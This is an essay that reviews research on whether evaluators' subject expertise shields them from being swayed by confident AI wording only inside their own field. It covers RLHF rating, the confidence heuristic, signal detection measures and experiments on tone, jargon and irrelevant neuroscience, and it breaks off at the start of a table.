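# Whether evaluator expertise protects only inside the evaluator's own field

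## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Suppose a cardiologist rates an AI system's answers. One answer confidently recommends verapamil, a common blood-pressure drug, for a patient whose weakened heart no longer pumps enough blood. She knows that verapamil can make this kind of heart failure worse, so she marks the answer as wrong. The next item is about contract law. A user in England asked whether a spoken agreement to sell a house binds both sides, and the answer was an equally confident yes. English law requires a signed written contract, but she never studied law and the answer reads like a solicitor's letter, so she marks it as correct.

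Her mistake has two possible explanations, and a single rating isn't enough to tell them apart. She may not know the law, in which case she would have accepted the answer in any tone. Or the confident tone may have helped persuade her, and a version full of "probably" and "it may depend" would have made her pause.

A confident tone can mislead evaluators, meaning anyone who judges an AI output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2023) that crowdworkers overlook more factual errors in assertive answers. An obvious remedy is to hire people who know the subject, but their expertise may protect them from a confident tone only inside their own field.

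### Where the ratings go

Developers use ratings like the cardiologist's in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that human raters prefer. Raters are evaluators who are paid to produce labels or preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method, which starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

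Training can therefore pass raters' biases on to the model. If raters accept false claims more often when the wording is confident, the reward model can learn to score confident wording higher, and training will then favor more of it. Lambert describes several biases that can be passed on this way, including a preference for long answers and for flattery. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, and AI systems supply some of the feedback that people used to give. But according to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Where a company distributes tasks among credentialed raters from several fields, a doctor can end up rating a legal answer.

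Research on scalable oversight addresses a harder version of the same problem. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Researchers are looking for methods, such as staged debates between models, that let people give reliable labels or criticism on tasks they could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production.

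Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, argue that finding better experts will not be enough to solve the problem, because even the best human experts know only one narrow area. A question that requires knowledge of cardiology, oncology and contract law is partly outside every evaluator's expertise.

### Three statements in one

"Expertise protects only inside the expert's own field" packs together three statements:

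1. Surface cues move factuality judgments. A surface cue is a feature of presentation, such as tone, jargon or length, that can change a judgment without bearing on truth. A factuality judgment is a decision on whether a statement is true, as distinct from whether the evaluator likes the answer.
2. Expertise shrinks that effect when the statement belongs to the evaluator's own field.
3. The shrinkage disappears when the statement belongs to another field.

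The claim fails if any of these fails. If experts respond to tone in their own field as much as anyone else does, they have no protection to lose outside it. If they are equally protected in other fields, perhaps because medical training teaches a general suspicion of confident claims, then their protection does not depend on the field.

The claim has a plausible mechanism. People often take stated confidence as a sign that the speaker is credible and knows the subject, a habit known as the confidence heuristic. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* adds that showing confidence backfires when feedback on accuracy is available. An expert judging an answer in her own field has something like that feedback, since she can compare the answer with what she knows. Outside her field, she relies mostly on how the answer sounds. But she may also notice that she knows too little to judge it and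 become more careful, so the mechanism alone does not show that the claim is true.

### Whose field is it?

A statement is in-field if it falls within the specialty in which the evaluator trained or works, and out-of-field if it does not. It is hard to predict from the claim how well expertise protects in adjacent fields, which share methods or vocabulary with the evaluator's own. A lung specialist, for example, can follow a cardiology answer and will catch some of the nonsense in it, but the same familiarity might also lead her to trust an answer that she cannot really check.

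Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgment outside their own domain. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of someone who can reliably assess claims about the evolution of viruses but will typically lack the competence to assess whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs. A newspaper reader might well see both as questions about the pandemic and ask the same person, because the border between domains can be hard to see from outside.

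Researchers often sort participants by degree because degrees are easy to ask about. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, counted everyone with a graduate or professional degree as an expert and then grouped the experts by discipline. This is a reasonable but crude start, because people with the same degree can have different expertise. One cardiologist may treat heart failure every day, another may have spent twenty years on heart rhythm, and a third may have negotiated hospital contracts for a decade and know a fair amount of law.

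A knowledge test comes closer to measuring expertise. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), participants chose two subjects in which they felt knowledgeable, from a list that included biology and video games, and were assigned two more at random. They answered thirty multiple-choice questions per subject and got 73% right in the subjects they had chosen and 57% in the others, so their choices did reflect a difference in knowledge. Within a single subject, though, the best and worst participants were on average 51 percentage points apart. Comparing extremes exaggerates the spread, but a label that accounts for a 16-point difference still leaves a lot of variation among the people it covers.

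### Less accurate, or more easily swayed?

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, helps separate the two explanations of the cardiologist's mistake. An evaluator scores a hit when she accepts a true statement and makes a false alarm when she accepts a false one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies these terms to AI advice, treating the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of incorrect advice as a false alarm.

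Two numbers follow from these rates. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, define them for true and false headlines as

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

where H is the share of true statements that a person accepts, FA is the share of false statements that she accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The first number, d′, measures discrimination, or how well she separates true from false. At zero she is guessing. The second, c, is her threshold for accepting anything at all. A positive c means that she leans towards "false", a negative c that she leans towards "true".

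Discrimination and threshold can change independently. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, asked 760 people to judge 32 news headlines, half of them true, and gave about half of the participants only six seconds per headline. Accuracy was 72.7% without the time limit and 69.6% with it. The hurried participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but their threshold for calling a headline true was no different. In earlier experiments that Sultan and colleagues describe, political sympathy affected the threshold instead, with people more willing to call a headline true when it suited their own politics.

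Leaving one's field could act like the six-second limit. The cardiologist would be worse at telling true from false in law than in medicine, but a confident tone would sway her no more than it does at work. This would be a loss of discrimination, whereas the claim is about cue effects, which are changes in a judgment when only the surface cue changes and the content stays the same. Even strong evidence that doctors judge legal claims poorly would therefore not support the claim.

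Showing that novices rely more heavily on AI is not enough either. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested AI investment advice in different styles, and participants with less investment expertise felt more influenced by the AI, by about half a standard deviation. The analysis found no reliable interaction between expertise and style, meaning no sign that style mattered more to one group than to the other. This is weak evidence of absence, because each level of the factors had only 36 to 52 high-expertise participants and the styles were forms of personalization rather than degrees of assertiveness. Still, it shows that a study can find a difference between experts and novices in overall influence without finding one in the effect of a cue.

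### An example with invented numbers

The figures below are invented. They show the share of false claims that evaluators accept as true.

| | Hedged wording | Assertive wording | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-field evaluators | 15% | 20% | 5 points |
| Out-of-field evaluators | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Out-of-field evaluators do worse in both columns. Even with hedged wording they accept 25 points more of the false claims, a gap that has nothing to do with assertiveness. The claim concerns the cue effects, which are the 5 points that assertive wording adds in-field and the 20 points it adds out-of-field. It predicts the 15-point difference between them. If out-of-field evaluators accepted 45% of the assertive false claims instead of 60%, they would still be much less accurate than the in-field evaluators, but the cue effect would be 5 points for both groups and the prediction would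 fail.

Percentage points can mislead here because the same small drop in a person's threshold changes more judgments when she is near fifty-fifty than when she rejects nearly everything. Going from 15% to 20% is a shift of about 0.19 on the z scale. Starting from 40%, the same shift leads to about 48%, a rise of 8 points rather than 5, even though the effect of tone on her threshold is the same. In the invented table, the out-of-field shift is about 0.51, so most of the 15-point difference remains after correcting for this. A real study with these baselines that found a rise of 5 points in-field and 8 points out-of-field would have found almost no difference in the effect of tone.

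The table also leaves out true claims. Suppose that out-of-field evaluators accept 70% of true claims in hedged wording. If they accept 85% in assertive wording, d′ is about 0.78 for both wordings, and the assertive tone has only lowered their threshold for accepting claims, true or false. If they still accept 70%, d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.27, and assertive wording has made them worse at telling true claims from false ones. The false alarms are identical in the two scenarios, but a warning to be stricter with confident answers could correct only the lowered threshold, not the lost discrimination.

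### The experiment that would decide it

Cardiologists and contract lawyers judge the same statements, some about heart failure and some about contracts. Half of the statements on each subject are true. Every statement has an assertive and a hedged version with the same content and roughly the same length, and each evaluator sees only one of the two. Peters and colleagues similarly rotated 18 research conclusions through three wordings each, with each participant seeing a given conclusion only once. The cardiologists and lawyers look nothing up and judge only whether each statement is true. Asking which answer they prefer, or which of two writers knows more (the task that Bower and colleagues set), would measure something else.

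If the claim is right, changing the wording from hedged to assertive will increase the cardiologists' false alarms more when they judge contracts than when they judge heart failure, and the lawyers will show the reverse pattern.

Few studies have all of these parts, and what a study can prove depends on which part it lacks. A study without false statements has no false alarms to count. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) tested AI responses at three levels of confidence, but the AI was always correct in the fact-checking task, so anyone persuaded by the confident tone ended up with the right answer.

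If a test leaves out true statements, general suspicion looks like skill. For example, Bad News, a game meant to help players spot fake news, would have looked successful if players had been judged on fake headlines alone. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the available data and found that in all but two cases the game made players readier to call news false without making them better at telling false from true.

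A study that uses only one wording can show that experts make more errors outside their field, but not whether tone contributes to those errors. A study that covers only one field can compare experts with laypeople, but cannot show where the experts' protection ends. If different people judge the two fields, differences between those people, including how suspicious they are by temperament, could explain the results. And if only cardiologists take part, a larger cue effect on contracts might just mean that the contract statements were harder or left more room for tone to affect judgment. Including lawyers guards against this, because the statements outside the cardiologists' field are within the lawyers' own.

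Even the right data cannot test the claim if the analysis ignores whether the evaluator's field matches the subject. In the study by Peters and colleagues, psychologists and biomedical researchers each rated conclusions from both fields. The statistical models described in the paper tested whether wording affected some groups more than others, but had no term for whether a conclusion came from the rater's own field.

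Testing whether the protection "disappears", as the third statement says, also requires a group of laypeople. If cardiologists and laypeople both show a cue effect of 20 points on contract law, the cardiologists' expertise doesn't protect them there. If laypeople show 30 points and cardiologists show 20, expertise still protects outside the field, but less than inside it.

The test needs many judgments because a difference between two differences is noisy. With the invented rates above, and assuming every judgment is independent, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way with 100 judgments in each of the four cells, too wide to exclude zero. Using 400 judgments per cell would reduce the margin to about 9 points.

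## How assertive wording changes factuality ratings

The claim that expertise protects evaluators only inside their own field assumes that tone affects factuality judgments. The main evidence that it does comes from a paper Hosking and colleagues presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. They had language models write answers in confident and unsure tones, asked crowdworkers to mark the factual errors, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves.

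### The crowdworker experiment

Each prompt asked for a summary of a supplied news article, a description of an Amazon product based on its title and specifications, or an answer to a how-to question from the website WikiHow, such as how to make sloe gin. Five language models wrote 1,500 answers in total.

The crowdworkers saw only the prompts and the answers, not the instructions used to vary the style of the answers. For assertive answers, the instruction was "Respond authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic." For hedged answers, it was to reply cautiously and defensively, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Two other instructions changed the complexity of the language. One was to use short words, as if writing for a child, and the other was to use long words and technical terms. A fifth set of answers had no extra instruction.

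Hosking and colleagues recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. One group scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. Another marked each of seven possible errors as present or absent. A third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked.

The error checkers' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt, which was sometimes a whole news article, and check both answers for all seven errors.

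An instruction to sound knowledgeable might also change how many errors a model actually makes, so the researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves and used these "expert" annotations to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers in which each group of annotators found a factual error. It leaves out refusals, which made up 24% of the hedged answers and 3.5% of the answers written without an extra instruction.

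| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 points |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 points |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 points |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 points |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 points |

The crowdworkers reported too few errors under every instruction, especially in assertive answers. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in hedged answers, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented information from the prompt, where the gap between the two groups was 6.0 points for hedged answers and 16.7 points for assertive ones.

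### Was it the tone?

The content of the answers changed along with their wording, so this test did not isolate the effect of assertive wording. Hosking and colleagues noticed that hedged answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which may be why they found fewer errors in them. The gap could then be wider for assertive answers because there were more errors to miss.

The table rules out the simplest version of this explanation. If the crowdworkers had caught a fifth of all errors regardless of tone, they would have reported errors in about 2.5% of hedged answers and 5% of assertive ones. They reported errors in 7.1% and 2.2%, a decrease from hedged to assertive answers, while the researchers' reports increased. It's still possible that the errors in assertive answers were harder to catch. A wrong quantity in a detailed recipe is easier to miss than a muddled remark about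 gin in general. Ruling this out would require comparing hedged and assertive answers with identical content.

The samples were also small. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 48 to 60 answers per instruction, and the rates for hedged and assertive answers correspond to 6 errors in 48 answers and 14 in 57. The gap is 17 points wider for assertive answers than for hedged ones, with a margin of error of about 15 points if all judgments are independent, which narrowly excludes zero. Sorting the answers by how assertive the third group found them, rather than by the hidden instruction, gave a similar result, with crowdworkers marking fewer errors in the more assertive answers. That analysis used far more answers, but it had no researchers' ratings to show how many errors the answers contained.

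Even if tone did cause the difference, it may have done so through a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises ratings of specific qualities. In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers sometimes saw an answer that belonged to a different prompt. They marked it down for factuality as well as relevance, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

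The ratings of repetition also point to a halo effect. Crowdworkers found repetition in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. For hedged answers, the figures were 2.3% and 4.2%. A confident tone might be reasonable evidence that a speaker knows the facts, but not that he avoids repeating himself. Some of the crowdworkers' leniency towards assertive answers therefore probably has little to do with trusting confident speakers.

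Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. This is also consistent with a halo effect, but the quality scores measure how much people liked the answers, not whether they thought them true. The correlation doesn't show whether people prefer assertive answers or perceive good answers as assertive.

The published rates don't show whether crowdworkers and researchers flagged the same answers. Some of the extra errors that crowdworkers reported in hedged answers may have been true statements that sounded doubtful. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether assertive wording made people worse at separating true from false or only more willing to accept whatever they read.

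Hosking and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that tone affects factuality judgments. But they did not vary the annotators' specialties, so it does not show whether knowing a subject weakens the effect, or whether any such protection is limited to the evaluator's own field. The "experts" were the researchers themselves, who rated carefully but had no special training in topics such as sloe gin. They also knew the hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The gap between their ratings and the annotators' thus has more to do with effort than with expertise.

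### Tone, length, fluency and jargon

Assertiveness is easy to confuse with jargon, fluency and length. Take the false claim that honey is safe for a six-month-old baby. (It can cause botulism in the first year of life.) "Honey is safe at six months" is assertive, and "Honey is probably safe at six months, but I'm not certain" is hedged. "Honey poses no toxicological risk to infants aged six months" is about as assertive as the first version but has more jargon. "For baby of six month is safe honey" is just as assertive but much less fluent. Adding three sentences about the vitamins in honey would make the answer longer but no more assertive.

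Fluency can hardly explain the results of the crowdworker experiment, because nearly all the answers were fluent. Raters in the earlier part of the study found grammar or spelling mistakes in only about 1% of answers, so Hosking and colleagues dropped that category.

Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. They found errors in 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones. The researchers found fewer errors in complex answers, but their percentages correspond to 15 errors in 60 answers and 11 in 59, a difference of only four. Long words in a product description are also a mild form of jargon, so this null result is weak evidence on whether technical language in a specialist field can mislead. Complexity and assertiveness were not fully separate either, since the third group of raters tended to see simply worded answers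 as less assertive.

Length is a more serious alternative to tone as an explanation for the ratings, because the hedged answers were shorter. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied tone and length independently. Their participants read a question and a language model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The model said it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Each level of confidence came in a long version, a short version and a version of about nine words with no explanation, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

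Only the tone differs in that last version, so it comes much closer to isolating the effect of the cue than the hidden instructions do. Each participant saw a given question once, in one of the nine styles. Participants gave higher probabilities to "somewhat sure" answers than to "not sure" answers, and the highest to "sure" answers. This held for multiple-choice and short-answer questions and for all three models tested.

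Participants also believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare answers. The extra text lowered their threshold for believing an answer but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, with moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

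The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the questions. When they answered multiple-choice questions themselves, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The study therefore measures how tone affects people who know little about the subject, and has no knowledgeable group to compare them with.

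### Why people believe confident speakers

Believing a confident speaker is often sensible. According to *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), it works when speakers express confidence in proportion to what they know and want the same outcome as their listeners. Two friends choosing a restaurant meet both conditions, but a used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years fails the second, because he profits if the buyer believes him.

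Pulford and colleagues tested this with pairs of students who had to pick the same suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a police-style composite picture that the other couldn't see. One picture closely resembled the suspect and the other resembled nobody in particular. In a pilot study, people who chose the right face from a good likeness were 71% confident on average, compared with 38% for people who chose a wrong face from a poor one. Confidence therefore helped indicate who had the better evidence, and the main experiment confirmed that it made partners more persuasive.

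Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge misleads people when the two don't match. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One was well calibrated, meaning his stated probabilities matched how often he was right, and the other was overconfident. According to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, both advisers correctly predicted the same number of stocks, yet most participants thought the overconfident one more knowledgeable. In the third experiment, confidence also affected how many correct predictions participants thought an adviser had made. Price and Stone took these results as evidence for the confidence heuristic.

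The advantage of assertive wording has limits. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. In the experiments reported in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, an error could damage a confident witness's credibility more than an unsure witness's.

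But confident advisers lose credibility for their errors only if someone notices them. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser. Some advisers claimed to be 95% confident on average, and others only 30%. For the first five photographs, participants learned the true weight after each guess, and they gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who kept getting it wrong. In a second study, participants either couldn't check the adviser's accuracy or had to pay to do so, and confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate.

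The second study also found that the more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying his record. A confident tone can therefore do harm both by making a claim more believable and by making a check seem unnecessary. The crowdworkers who looked for factual errors faced a similar choice about whether to check. They could use Google, but every search took time for which they earned nothing extra.

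An expert can often judge an answer in her own field without looking anything up. If a cardiologist spots one obvious mistake in a confident answer about heart failure, she may doubt the rest of it. To check an answer about a contract, she would have to look up the law, and a confident answer gives her less reason to do so. Pulford and colleagues also mention earlier research in which confidence was especially persuasive to people with little expertise. But none of these experiments compared the same expert in two fields.

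### When the confident speaker is a language model

The confidence heuristic works only if speakers sound less sure when they know less, and language models do this poorly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. When prompts encouraged such expressions, the models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those that expressed doubt. Tone therefore carried some information, but far less than a phrase like "I'm certain" suggests.

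Zhou and colleagues then tested how people respond to such phrases. They used questions about little-known capitals, such as Palau's, and showed 25 participants only the beginning of an AI system's answer, like "I think it's...". Participants had to decide whether to rely on the system or look up the answer later. They relied on the system about 90% of the time after a confident opening and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a hedge. They relied on plain openings, which expressed neither confidence nor doubt, about as often as confident ones.

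People thus seem to treat a plain statement as a confident one. The crowdworker experiment also supports this. Hedged answers narrowed the gap between crowdworkers and researchers by 10.7 points compared with answers written without an extra instruction, while answers written to be more assertive widened it by only 6.2. The samples are too small for that difference to be strong evidence on its own. But in datasets where people had chosen the better of two texts, Zhou and colleagues found that hedges were more common in the rejected texts (5.02%) than in the chosen ones (4.47%). Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts. People seem to penalize hedges more than they reward emphasis, which affects models trained on their choices. It also matters for the design of experiments, because a study that compared emphatic with plain wording could miss most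 of the effect of tone.

Showing only the beginning of an answer isolates the cue well, but it also means that participants never judged a fact. Like the cardiologist with the contract, they could rely only on the cue. Even a participant who knew the capital of Palau could not have used that knowledge to check the answer.

In another part of the study, a few confident errors made people less able to use an answer's tone, even when tone was reliable and they received feedback. Participants saw complete answers over 50 rounds, won a point for relying on a correct one, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and learned the result each time. When confident answers were right and hedged ones wrong, participants made good decisions 97% of the time. A second group saw five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds and relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds,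 confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong, but this group made good decisions only 86% of the time.

A model's internal probabilities often indicate its reliability better than its wording does. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's ratings with the probability that the model internally assigned to its answer. For explanations written without instructions about tone, the model's probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The ratings of people who read the explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing.

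Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed the ratings from their nine-style experiment, keeping only those where the model happened to sound sure when its internal confidence was high and unsure when it was low. In this subset, the gap shrank and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tone can therefore help raters when it is informative, and raters who learned to ignore it would lose that help.

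Matching a model's wording to its confidence would still leave some confident errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results and found that models' confidence signals typically separate right from wrong answers to realistic factual questions with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. In its example, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of its correct answers.

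### Evidence from newer models

No close replication of the crowdworker experiment with current models seems to exist. The nearest follow-up, *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), extends the work on country capitals. It tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, all released in 2024, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, prompting them to express a degree of certainty with every answer. Of GPT-4o's most confident answers, 15% were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The error rate was 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one, and each Llama model was about as accurate when it sounded unsure as when it sounded sure.

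GPT-4o's lower error rate makes a confident tone safer to believe on average, but it doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot. Rathi and colleagues also had bilingual participants do the task in two languages, and found that they relied on confident wording at high rates in every language tested. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so they may read less doubt into a hedge. How strongly a phrase affects a rater thus depends partly on what she is used to hearing. That could also differ between professions, but this study did not test it.

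A model's confidence can also depend on who seems to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models how likely each of four options was to be the correct one. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they totaled roughly 198% to 315% when the researchers presented the options as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they presented them as the user's. The options were the same in both cases, so the extra confidence did not come from what the models knew.

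Recent experiments disagree about how well people spot wrong answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine, each with an indicator of confidence such as a percentage or a label. They rated correct answers at 3.77 for accuracy and incorrect ones at 3.62, a difference of less than a fifth of the typical spread in the ratings. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found a much clearer difference between genuine and made-up answers. Some errors are easier to spot than others, so the effect of a cue on ratings of obvious errors may not predict its effect on ratings of subtle ones.

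The same study tested whether a system that sometimes refuses to answer seems more reliable when it does answer. Participants rated its definitive answers no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They apparently did not treat its admissions of ignorance as a reason to trust its other answers.

Hedging can also leave false beliefs in place. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), crowdworkers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a language model's response to them. Some responses disputed the statement only indirectly, and others mixed disagreement with affirmation. Most forms of disagreement did not reliably convey that the statement was false. A rater who has learned to be wary of confident answers could still miss the correction in a response that has the facts right.

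## Experiments that compare people inside and outside their own field

Several older experiments compared experts with other people, which the experiments on tone did not do. They are the main evidence on whether knowing a subject weakens the effect of a surface cue, and whether that protection is limited to the expert's own field. However, they tested a different cue from tone, usually irrelevant technical language added to an explanation or a research summary, and their participants mostly rated how good a text was rather than whether it was true.

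### Irrelevant neuroscience

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know than when they judge what they know themselves, which only restates the finding. A second version of each explanation also attributed the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This addition was irrelevant because knowing where in the brain something happens doesn't explain why people make this mistake.

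The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 neuroscience experts. They rated how satisfying the explanations were from −3 to 3, and all three groups preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations, but not the experts'. It lowered the experts' ratings of good explanations.

These results fit the first two parts of the claim, that surface cues affect judgments and that expertise weakens the effect inside the expert's field. But Weisberg and colleagues tested the three groups in separate experiments and analyzed them separately. If a cue reliably affects 81 novices but not 48 experts, the two groups may still not differ much, because an effect is more likely to be missed in a smaller sample. All the explanations also came from the same area, so the experiments could not show where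 the experts' protection ends.

The added neuroscience also made the explanations longer. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested whether length caused the effect. People found longer explanations more satisfying, but neuroscience also increased satisfaction independently of length.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, put people with different levels of expertise into a single online experiment. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis. They had hoped for 1,000 participants but got 430, who gave 1,624 ratings. Participants saw up to four of the original 18 findings, each with a different one of the four types of explanation, and reported their own expertise on a six-level scale.

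Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise (interaction p < 0.001). The table shows the effect at each level of expertise, calculated from the published model. A value of 2 means the neuroscience doubled the odds of a higher rating, for example by raising the chance from 50% to 67%. A value below 1 means it lowered ratings.

| Level of expertise | Participants | Effect of neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
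|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field | 51 | × 0.6 |

In the same model, replacing a bad explanation with a good one also doubled the odds. So for people with only a high school diploma, adding a pointless sentence about the brain had about the same effect as improving the explanation.

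Väth and colleagues expected irrelevant neuroscience to help bad explanations more than good ones, and expertise to reduce this effect. They found no reliable sign of the three-way interaction between quality, neuroscience and expertise that this would have produced. They also found no reliable sign that experts were better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some senior neuroscientists gave 2 or 3 points to explanations that explained nothing.

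In signal detection terms, irrelevant neuroscience seems to have changed people's threshold for approving of an explanation, whether good or bad. The change was smaller in neuroscientists than in other people, but neuroscientists were not measurably better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

### Is it neuroscience or scientific training?

Comparing neuroscientists with other scientists could show whether the neuroscientists' protection is specific to their field. Väth and colleagues had 73 participants with natural science degrees and 84 neuroscientists. Their table seems to show that the natural scientists were barely affected, but that estimate depends heavily on how everyone else responded, because the model requires the estimated effect to change by the same amount, on a logarithmic scale, between each of the six levels and the next.

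The model would show a steady decline across all six levels even if any scientific training removed the effect and neuroscience training added nothing, a pattern that would contradict the claim. It would also show a decline if natural scientists were as impressed as laypeople and only neuroscientists resisted, a pattern that would support the claim. According to Väth and colleagues, plots of the data showed no sign that a straight line was a bad fit, but ratings at every level covered most of the scale, which makes a sudden step hard to see. The data are public, so anyone could estimate the effect separately for natural scientists.

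Even that comparison would mix field with seniority. Both neuroscience levels require a doctorate or an academic post, but the natural science category would include both a chemistry professor and a recent chemistry graduate.

Väth and colleagues also report a classroom experiment, run between 2008 and 2022, with 887 undergraduates in biology and biochemistry. Each student rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge, either good or bad and with or without irrelevant neuroscience, on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. The students had some scientific training but were not neuroscientists, and the neuroscience hardly improved their opinion of the bad explanation.

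This may have more to do with the finding being explained, the curse of knowledge, than with the students. In the online experiment, Väth and colleagues saw a very similar pattern for the same finding among participants with roughly comparable education. Ratings in that experiment varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so a result based on a single finding can't show that scientific training protects people in general.

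### A meaningless equation

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) used mathematics as the cue. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, suspected that researchers with little mathematical training were too impressed by equations. He recruited 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to rate the quality of two published studies from their abstracts. One study was about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects Black and white job seekers.

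For each participant, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence describing a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation. Eriksson had adapted the sentence from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and the equation meant nothing there. Participants rated both abstracts from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many points higher they rated the one with the equation. The 95% intervals are calculated from the averages and standard deviations Eriksson reports.

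| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage from the equation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
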